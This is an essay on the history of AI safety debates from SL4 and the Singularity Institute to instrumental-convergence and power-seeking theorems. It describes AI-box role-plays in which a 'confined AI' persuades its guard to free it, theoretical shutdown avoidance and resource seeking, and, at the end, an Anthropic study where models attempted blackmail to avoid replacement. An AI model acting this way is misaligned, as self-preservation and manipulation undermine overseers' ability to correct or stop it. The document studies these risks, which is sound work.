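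Yudkowsky thought it "a real possibility" that 80% of people, even after extrapolation, would vote to exclude the other 20%. A reader, Christian Rovner, objected that some rights should not depend on any vote. Yudkowsky answered that programmers who wrote in a list of rights would be imposing their own morality on everyone, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong himself. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This is a weak safeguard, because the whole future would depend on one person's judgement of a world that might be very hard to understand.

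Another objection concerns the decision to start. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to AI development, raised it in October 2026 on Doom Debates, a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. She accused Yudkowsky of having planned a coup, in which his small team would build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single step that decisively changes the world's situation. Shapira replied that the proposal already had consent built in, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore asked when he would have done so.

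Each is right about a different stage. Once the AI was running, it would shut down if it predicted that people would reject it on reflection. But predicting that people would agree is not the same as getting their agreement, and nobody outside the project would have had a say in switching it on. Yudkowsky wrote that people should not act on a friend's supposed volition beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people predict badly and like to meddle. He thought an AI would call for different precautions, but the people who launched it would still have had ordinary human weaknesses.

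### Hibbard's smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a much simpler goal in 2001. Engineers would first train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build it into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so that the machines would learn to make people happy. Hibbard also wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky had advised against.

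Yudkowsky attacked this kind of design in his 2004 essay, without naming Hibbard. He wrote that an AI that learned from pictures of smiling people would fill the solar system with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection absurd. He replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and it would not mistake a molecule for a happy human.

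Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that accuracy on ordinary examples was not enough. Many rules can sort the training pictures correctly and still disagree about things outside the training set, and a powerful optimiser would search among those things for the highest reward. Later research supports him on this point, since researchers have made images that look like noise to people but that a neural network confidently labels as a familiar object. Hibbard was right that recognition would improve enormously, and current AI models can easily explain the difference between a smile and happiness, but this does not settle whether a trained system would act on that difference.

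### Teaching people to think

SL4's members also argued about whether people could keep a superhuman AI locked up. In role-plays known as AI-box experiments, one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another, who played its guard, into releasing it. Some guards did release it, but the players kept most of the conversations secret, so outsiders could not judge the arguments.

Progress on Friendly AI itself was slow. The memoirist recalls that many members accepted the danger but could not help, and came to blame bad reasoning more than a lack of intelligence. Yudkowsky became so frustrated with the memoirist's attempts at probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs that the 2001 book had used in its example. The guide appeared in 2003 and was widely read.

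Muehlhauser gives a strategic reason for the turn to teaching. If humanity may get only one attempt at superintelligence, researchers have to foresee mistakes because they cannot learn by trial and error. The institute therefore needed people who could reason well without quick feedback. A weakness of this plan was that people also need feedback to find out whether their reasoning has improved.

Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily until 2009. His posts, known as the Sequences, cover probability, common errors of judgement, language, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. They became the starting material for LessWrong, a group blog that opened in 2009. Its readers called themselves rationalists, and it was soon about a thousand times as active as SL4. During these years the institute also gained Peter Thiel as a donor and began its annual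 Singularity Summits.

### Decisions that other minds can predict

LessWrong's best-known technical work concerned decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The standard puzzle, Newcomb's problem, involves two boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the other if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The average winnings are:

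One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice can cause, still recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled both boxes or left one empty, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only one.

The puzzle mattered to Yudkowsky because an AI is a program, and another AI could predict it by reading or running a copy of its code. An AI that reasoned causally and could foresee such situations would have a reason to rewrite its own decision rule, and its designers could not be sure what it would become. In his *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), an agent chooses as if it were settling the result of the calculation that both it and the predictor carry out, so it takes one box. Defenders of the causal theory reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people, and that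 a rational player should still take the extra $1,000.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had run a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist, developed a related approach called updateless decision theory. An agent using it decides in advance on the best overall rule for responding to whatever it might observe, then keeps to that rule. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told members of his old list that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong, where he had set out his thoughts on decision theory. The discussions there led to a workshop and a private mailing list. Muehlhauser at first called the private list's work some of the "most advanced" in the world, but the wording became "most interesting" after a reader objected that this was in many senses false.

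### What the institute did not read or publish

Muehlhauser's 2012 account is critical of the institute's early habits, although he worked with Yudkowsky and apologised for giving him more space than Hanson or Bostrom. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "both frustrating and brilliant". He said it was disorganised, used invented words such as "supergoal" where other researchers had standard ones, and cited almost none of the relevant literature. He listed more than 30 earlier works that it could have mentioned, by writers including Good, Moravec and Hutter. In January 2006 Yudkowsky still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite".

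At least one omission, a 1982 proposal by Good, was close to his own subject. Good suggested giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out general theories from them. This was an early version of the idea that a machine should learn human values instead of following a fixed list. Muehlhauser's defence is that the book discussed self-improvement, human extinction and wireheading, which academic writers on machine ethics mostly ignored. The two groups had little contact, and each missed useful ideas from the other.

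The institute also published little that outsiders could check. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky studied how a program can reason about its own reasoning, with help at different times from Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc. They published almost none of the results, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI before safety research had caught up. The secrecy was consistent with their fears, but it also kept the work from criticism that might have improved it. By March 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011. Muehlhauser was then its director, and the comparison made his reforms look good.

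## Artificial general intelligence as a named research field, 1997 to 2012

Yudkowsky's institute wanted to work out how to make a superhuman machine safe before anyone built one. Others in the same circles wanted to start building, and they needed colleagues, money and a name for their work.

### A name coined twice

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a Foresight Institute conference. He used the term for AI systems at least as fast and as complex as a human brain that could learn, reason about the world in general, and do nearly any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to resemble the brain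 or be conscious.

Gubrud argued that human limits had slowed weapons development in the Cold War, because people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. Factories run by AGI would not have these limits, and a fully automated production system could build copies of itself. If such a system doubles its output every cycle, a country that starts one cycle after its rival has half as many weapons, and a country that starts three cycles late has an eighth. Each side would want to start first, and the leader might attack before the other caught up. Gubrud thought only an integrated international security system could ultimately prevent this. His case depends heavily on the doubling, and nobody has yet built factories that copy themselves.

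The term did not catch on until Shane Legg thought of it independently. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that existing programs such as Deep Blue were weak, which seemed wrong. Philosophers also used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel admitted that "general" was inaccurate too, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

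Goertzel dates the book to 2005, although the publisher, Springer, gives 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years after choosing the title. He told Muehlhauser that he met Gubrud at the 2009 AGI conference, but his essay places the meeting at the second AGI conference, "in 2010". The second conference took place in 2009, so 2010 is probably a slip.

### Conferences open to every approach

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to encourage the whole field, but that one of his main goals was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. Bruce Klein had tried to raise the money from investors, with little success. Klein concluded that AGI needed a higher profile first, which led to the 2006 workshop in Bethesda. Klein handled the logistics, while Goertzel invited researchers he knew. Goertzel said he would never have thought of organising conferences without Klein.

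The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and the series has been annual since. Goertzel wrote personally to researchers who might be sympathetic. He also invited keynote speakers who would not have submitted a paper but were willing to give a talk. He and his co-authors, some of whom worked at large companies such as IBM, published an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the mainstream periodical of AI research. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, ran the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang chose to publish a few good papers rather than many, and the journal stayed quiet. As late as 2013 it was missing from the main citation index, so many academics earned no credit with their universities for publishing there.

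The conferences did not favor any one approach to building AGI. Goertzel had strong opinions on how to build it but kept them out of the selection of papers. Marcus Hutter brought the mathematics of ideal agents, Paul Rosenbloom the SOAR tradition, and Selmer Bringsjord formal logic in the manner of John McCarthy. This openness helped a small group grow, and it suited a subject in which nobody knew what would work. But it also left the members without a common test, so they had no agreed way to tell which projects were making progress toward their shared goal.

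### What the members built

Goertzel's system began as commercial software at his company, Novamente. In 2008 the company and the Singularity Institute funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project based on part of Novamente's code. OpenCog keeps its knowledge in one large network, whose nodes stand for things or ideas and whose links stand for relations between them. Several programs work on this network at once. One draws uncertain conclusions from what the network contains, another evolves small programs that solve particular problems, and a third selects which parts of the network to focus on. Goertzel hoped that each program would help where another got stuck. By 2011 he was using OpenCog to control characters in virtual worlds, according to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011).

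Wang put his faith in a single method. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, starts from the idea that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or enough time, and must adapt anyway. AIXI, by contrast, has unlimited computing power by definition. NARS attaches two numbers to every statement it holds:

frequency = confirming cases ÷ all cases

confidence = all cases ÷ (all cases + k)

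Suppose NARS has data on ten swans, eight of them white. The statement "swans are white" then has a frequency of 8/10, or 0.8. Its confidence is 10/(10 + k), where k is a constant usually set to 1, which gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

| White swans seen | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Confidence here measures how little the next case could change the frequency. After an eleventh swan, the frequency will be either 8/11 or 9/11, and the confidence is 1 minus the gap between them, or 10/11. A single probability of 0.8 would not show whether it was based on ten swans or a hundred. Confidence also drops as NARS chains statements together. If "ravens are birds" has a frequency of 1 and "birds fly" a frequency of 0.9, both with a confidence of 0.9, then "ravens fly" gets a frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of only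 about 0.73. The scheme takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but its weakness is that somebody or something must first turn the world into statements like "this is a swan".

SOAR was older than either system. John Laird, Allen Newell and Rosenbloom developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It stores its knowledge as if-then rules, which propose possible next steps and rank them. When the rules don't single out one step, SOAR treats the deadlock as a new problem to solve, for instance by simulating the result of each step. It then saves the answer as a new rule, so the same deadlock does not occur again. SOAR flew simulated aircraft in an American military exercise in 1997. Rosenbloom later began a successor, Sigma, in which he tried to combine such rules with probabilities.

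None of these systems came close to human ability. In 2013 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that AGI research had produced "diverse, modest successes" but no dramatic ones.

### What the conference expected

In August 2007, while working with both Novamente and the Singularity Institute, Klein asked people online when AI would surpass human intelligence. AI Impacts describes the 888 people who replied as "friends" of an unspecified kind, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion.

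The conference of 2009 offered a better-informed group. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people who attended. They adapted their questionnaire from methods that other researchers had used to collect expert judgements on uncertain scientific questions. Each participant gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a child in the third year of primary school, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing people altogether. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives these median dates:

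| Chance that AI will have passed the Turing test | Median date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 |

The participants disagreed about the order of the milestones but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others. Some thought a machine might do Nobel-quality science before it could pass for a person. The researchers also asked how much sooner AGI would arrive with $100 billion of extra funding, though some forms listed $1 billion because of a typing error. The participants' estimates moved by only a few years, which suggests they thought the field lacked the necessary ideas.

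Twenty-one people at an AGI conference are not typical of AI researchers, and one of the three researchers, Ben Goertzel, had founded the conference. The attendees' forecast for the first milestone was optimistic but still too cautious. In 2025 a language model passed a five-minute version of the Turing test, though a test with longer and more expert questioning is harder to pass. The belief that money would make little difference seems more mistaken, since spending on computers has been central to the past decade's progress.

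### Legg's forecast

Legg was more optimistic than most people at the conference. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a December 2009 blog post, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put a 90% probability on the period from 2018 to 2036.

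Carl Shulman, a regular participant in these debates, challenged the 90% in the comments. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Shulman gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right". At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the forecast and added that he expected, within eight years, an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 neural networks could do each of these things, but nobody had shown a single network that did them all.

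Legg has since defined his forecast more precisely. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Inc. Russia reported that in November he raised the chance of reaching it before 2028 to 65%, after a run of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

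The forecast has hardly moved in a quarter of a century, which is unusual in this field, and present AI makes it look far more plausible than it did in 2009. It could still be wrong, since "before 2028" leaves only 13 months. Legg joked in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed by September 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but Legg called this premature.

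### Why few people expected large neural networks

Most members of the AGI community wanted a design that combined many parts, such as memory, reasoning, planning and language. Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) notes that participants in the 2009 survey thought AGI would probably integrate a wide range of approaches. Neural networks seemed at best one of the parts. The successful ones recognised handwriting or speech, which was the kind of narrow AI that the community had formed to get away from. Neural networks also had no obvious way to store a fact or follow an argument, which OpenCog, NARS and SOAR did from the beginning.

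The people who knew neural networks best were mostly absent from the AGI community. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no online presence and kept the subject out of their papers because they feared colleagues would call them cranks.

Legg came closest to predicting the route the field eventually took. He had begun a research post at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, and thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It learns from reward by reinforcement learning, which computer scientists had already described, although people had often told him it had nothing to do with AGI. He thought the hard part was the cortex, which builds a general model of the world, but guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years. The first candidate he listed was the deep belief network, a neural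 network that learns the patterns in its data one layer at a time. He had read that graphics cards could train such networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人*, reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had also persuaded him that the world's data would grow exponentially along with computing power.

Companies now build their models in a broadly similar way, by training a large network to predict data and then applying reinforcement learning. The details differ, since deep belief networks soon fell out of use. Legg also expected several other techniques to contribute, and did not foresee how capable a system could become by predicting text.

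### The "Scary Idea"

The builders and the Singularity Institute had been allies. While the institute helped to pay for OpenCog, Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute, though he directed only OpenCog there. The support faded after Michael Vassar became the institute's leader. In October 2010 Goertzel published a long attack on the institute's central belief, and IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, republished it. Readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

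Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that he had never found the argument for it written out, so he reconstructed it himself.

| Step in the argument | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Plausible, but great intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings |
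| Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon abandon them | Human values have kept changing through history and are fairly robust |
| At some level of ability an AI will probably improve itself explosively (a "hard takeoff"), and people will be unable to stop it | Possible, but only after an AI has plainly matched a very intelligent person, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual |
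| A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI's design is provably Friendly | Nobody can estimate this until there are early AGI systems to study |

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true, but objected that a frightening possibility is different from a likely outcome. Arithmetic supports his objection, since an argument with three steps, each 80% likely to be right given the ones before, is only 51% likely to be right overall. But a 51% chance of extinction, or even a 5% chance, would justify a great deal of caution, so showing that "very probably" is too strong does not settle what builders should do.

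He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to the real world only if current physics was correct, and it would need an exact mathematical statement of a goal such as "safety", which people understand mostly through experience. He suspected that any powerful mind running on limited hardware must be partly unpredictable. His theoretical design, GOLEM, might permit something like a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

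Goertzel wanted researchers to build simple AGI systems first, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and to study how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI than about a hard takeoff, and thought delay would also harm people, because advanced AI could cure diseases. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) developed this position as a middle course between holding AGI back and building it recklessly. So far events have gone roughly as he recommended. Companies learn about their models by testing them, and no leading model has been proven safe. This does not fully test his position, because the Scary Idea was about machines more capable than current models.

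Some people shared the institute's concern but disliked its plan. In a 2009 blog post quoted in *Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that relying on one provably correct design was "betting on one horse" and would almost certainly fail. He wanted the institute to act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, recorded a conversation in which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, wondered whether the comparison of AI safety to defusing a bomb was "completely off".

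Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument had some effect. Within days a LessWrong member, in a post titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute to address the chance of gradual development, the feasibility of proofs and the disagreement of most AI scientists. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) eventually reviewed the case for newcomers. Goertzel had also listed Bostrom among the informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. Four years after that list, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might threaten human existence and called for great caution. Goertzel (2015) then argued against Bostrom as well.

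Replies on LessWrong focused on whether intelligence leads to kindness. In the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one reader argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with people because a long partnership is worth more than a quick gain. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. Critics answered that the principle assumes the stronger side cannot replace the weaker. If a person produces one unit of goods a day, and a machine made from the same materials and energy would produce ten, an AI that cared only about output would gain more by building the machine than by trading with the person.

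In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. He conceded to Muehlhauser that, on this definition, a highly intelligent system might want to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, but he still felt this was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and that an agent that really wanted such a universe would not be mistaken to pursue it.

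## Arguments about what a superintelligence would want, 2003 to 2026

Goertzel's universe of Mickey Mouse images was a variation on the paperclip maximiser, an example the community already knew well. The paperclip maximiser is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Between 2003 and 2012 Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky worked out more careful arguments about which goals such a machine might have and how it would pursue them.

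### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the paperclip example twice, first to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second use illustrates an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also describes a subtler accident, in which the machine creates a world that people today might call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

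He still thought the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. Somebody would probably build it sooner or later, he thought, and it could then help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with nanotechnology.

It is unclear who first used the paperclip example. Yudkowsky was using it at about the same time, and Bostrom had made a similar point with park benches in 1998. They also disagree about what it illustrates. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which the designers aim for a sensible goal but the AI ends up valuing something else, such as a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip. Wording the goal better would not prevent this. Many readers instead imagine a factory owner who orders paperclips and gets far too many, which a better-worded order would prevent.

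### Omohundro's basic drives

The physicist Steve Omohundro gave a general reason to expect trouble from machines with harmless goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper at the first AGI conference in Memphis, where a speaker on military robots had joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. In his own ten minutes, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

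1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. A chess robot that somebody has switched off wins no more games.
3. If somebody gave the robot a different goal, it would also win fewer games.
4. With more energy, matter and computing power, it could win more.
5. With a better program, it would play better for the rest of its existence.
6. Almost any other goal could replace chess in steps 2 to 5.
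7. So, unless its designers prevent it, a sufficiently powerful system will protect itself and its goal, acquire resources and improve itself.

Omohundro expected self-improvement to make such systems more rational in the economist's sense. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and pays $100 for each move to a preferred city. After three moves the traveller is back at the start and $300 poorer. In competition, an agent suffers only for the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. But an AI that could inspect its own program would have a reason to look for all such weaknesses and fix those that required few resources.

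He allowed a few exceptions. Shulman had pointed out to him that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, to deter them from attacking.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. It applies only to systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the wider world and choose among those actions to achieve a goal. It does not apply to Deep Blue, which chose strong chess moves but had no information about its own power switch and no means of protecting it.

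### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated the question of which goals are possible from the question of how an agent would pursue them. His orthogonality thesis answers the question about goals:

1. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.
2. An agent can use that skill for any end.
3. Gaining more of the skill does not by itself give the agent a new final end.
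4. So almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The "almost" covers some odd cases. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner.

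The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom noted that giving a machine a chosen goal could still be hard, though he expected simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, to be easier to build in than human values.

Bostrom's account of how agents would behave is called the instrumental convergence thesis:

1. Some means would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations.
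2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise those means.
3. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

He listed five such means and gave reasons why an agent might do without each of them.

| Means | Why it helps | When an agent might not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | Copies with the same goal can do the work |
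| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will still pursue that goal | A changed goal would win the trust of others |
| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it gains |
| Resources | Almost every project uses matter and energy | Rivals have already taken what is within reach |

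Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different aims fill in tax returns, for example, without any urge to do so.

An agent with a modest goal could still keep seeking more resources. Bostrom imagined one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9% sure that it had counted correctly, and another inspection could raise that to 99.99%. If it cared about nothing else and checking again had no relevant downside, it would keep gathering resources for more checks. But an agent that placed even a small value on leaving things alone would soon stop.

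Together, the two theses imply that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi could have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove people as potential threats. Bostrom warned that such a machine would cooperate while doing so brought it more digits, but would stop as soon as it expected to gain more by destroying humanity. Good behaviour in tests of a weak machine would therefore be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

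### Complex and fragile value

Neither thesis rules out a superintelligence with good goals. Yudkowsky argued that goals which were only nearly good would not be enough:

1. Human values have many parts, and no short description covers them all.
2. A powerful AI will sacrifice any part that its goal leaves out whenever this gains more of a part that its goal includes.
3. There are some parts whose loss alone would leave the future almost worthless.
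4. So an AI with almost the right goal could produce an almost worthless future.

His best-known example, from a 2009 post in the Sequences, is boredom. An AI that understood every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

A simple example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose people value ten things, and an AI divides 100 units of effort equally among the nine that its goal mentions. Each of the nine gets about 11 units and the tenth gets none. People lose little if the value of the future is the sum of the ten, but they lose everything if it is the product, because one factor is zero. Premise 3 is in effect the claim that some human values should be multiplied together rather than added. Consciousness is a plausible case, since a great civilisation with nobody there to experience it seems worth very little. For many other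 values, such as a love of sport, adding seems closer to the truth.

People could also notice the missing value and correct the AI, but only if the AI let them. The argument from fragility is therefore much stronger if instrumental convergence also holds.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

Some researchers looked for a mathematical proof of instrumental convergence. Suppose that a cleaning robot will end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, or running in the kitchen, the hall or the study. The four endings are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 points, but nobody knows which ending has which value. The points can be assigned in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the robot can reach the best ending only if it keeps running. So three-quarters of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, although none of them includes survival as an aim. If there were 999 running endings instead of three,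 the share would be 99.9%.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They were responding to a long disagreement. Minsky had imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet into computers. Critics answered that such fears came from treating machines like people. Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by averaging over many possible reward functions R, each of which assigns a number to every state:

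power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and V*(s) is the highest total reward it can expect from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and cannot change that. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two permanent endings has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. With three such endings, the power is 3/4.

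They proved that if one set of options contains a copy of another, the larger set gives an agent more power under at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the smaller set does. They also proved that if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and has enough possible endings, most shufflings make it best to avoid any particular one, such as shutdown. Their example was the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to screens, including many unrelated to the game's score, therefore favour staying alive.

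The proofs cover only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds they can observe completely. They also give every shuffle equal weight, but designers do not choose goals by shuffling. A company that wants its robot to switch off at night will deliberately give the 10 points to that outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

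Turner later became much more critical of how people used the work, stressing that a trained network need not pursue the reward it was trained on. In 2023 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two later theorems that relax some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent which has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results are closer to real AI than the original theorems, but a forecast would still require knowing which goals training tends to produce.

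### The philosophers' objections

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case that superintelligence is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass people at everything requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis requires only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. In their view, a machine with only that skill would lack an ability that people have, and a generally intelligent machine could reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

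Bostrom's 2012 paper offers part of an answer, which is that a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp moral truths, even if such truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them. A defender can also argue that a machine could think about its goal without giving it up. It might understand every argument against paperclips and judge each one by how many paperclips would result from accepting it. These replies show that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but not that an AI able to reflect would usually keep its original goal.

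Dmitri Gallow accepted, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires might be random, and asked which choices would then be rational. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve one's own desires and to keep more choices open, but no similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the case for catastrophe gets only weak support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

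Thorstad mainly objects that writers conflate claims of very different strength. Even if power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that many agents will seek it, or that those who do will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such restraint.

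He also attacks the method of counting possible endings. He imagines designers replacing the robot's "off" state with 97 harmless dreams from which it can never wake. Dreams are now 97 of its 100 possible endings, so by the same reasoning 97% of goals favour falling asleep. If this reasoning were sound, designers could easily remedy shutdown resistance by adding such dreams. If it fails because a clever robot would regard all the dreams as much the same, then the number of endings was already a poor guide to its behaviour.

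Defenders can reply that real futures differ far more than dreams about sheep do, so most goals would still favour staying active. This is plausible, but it relies on assumptions about what the robot cares about, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders can also answer the bank example that human restraint comes from human values, which a machine might not share. Researchers can test how far existing models show restraint.

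### Goal conflict and shutdown in tests

In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional firm, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and found compromising information about the executive. In the version where the firm's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

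The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the rates do not estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. It is also unclear how far the models believed the story. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence that it was not merely playing along, if its written reasoning reflected what drove its choice.

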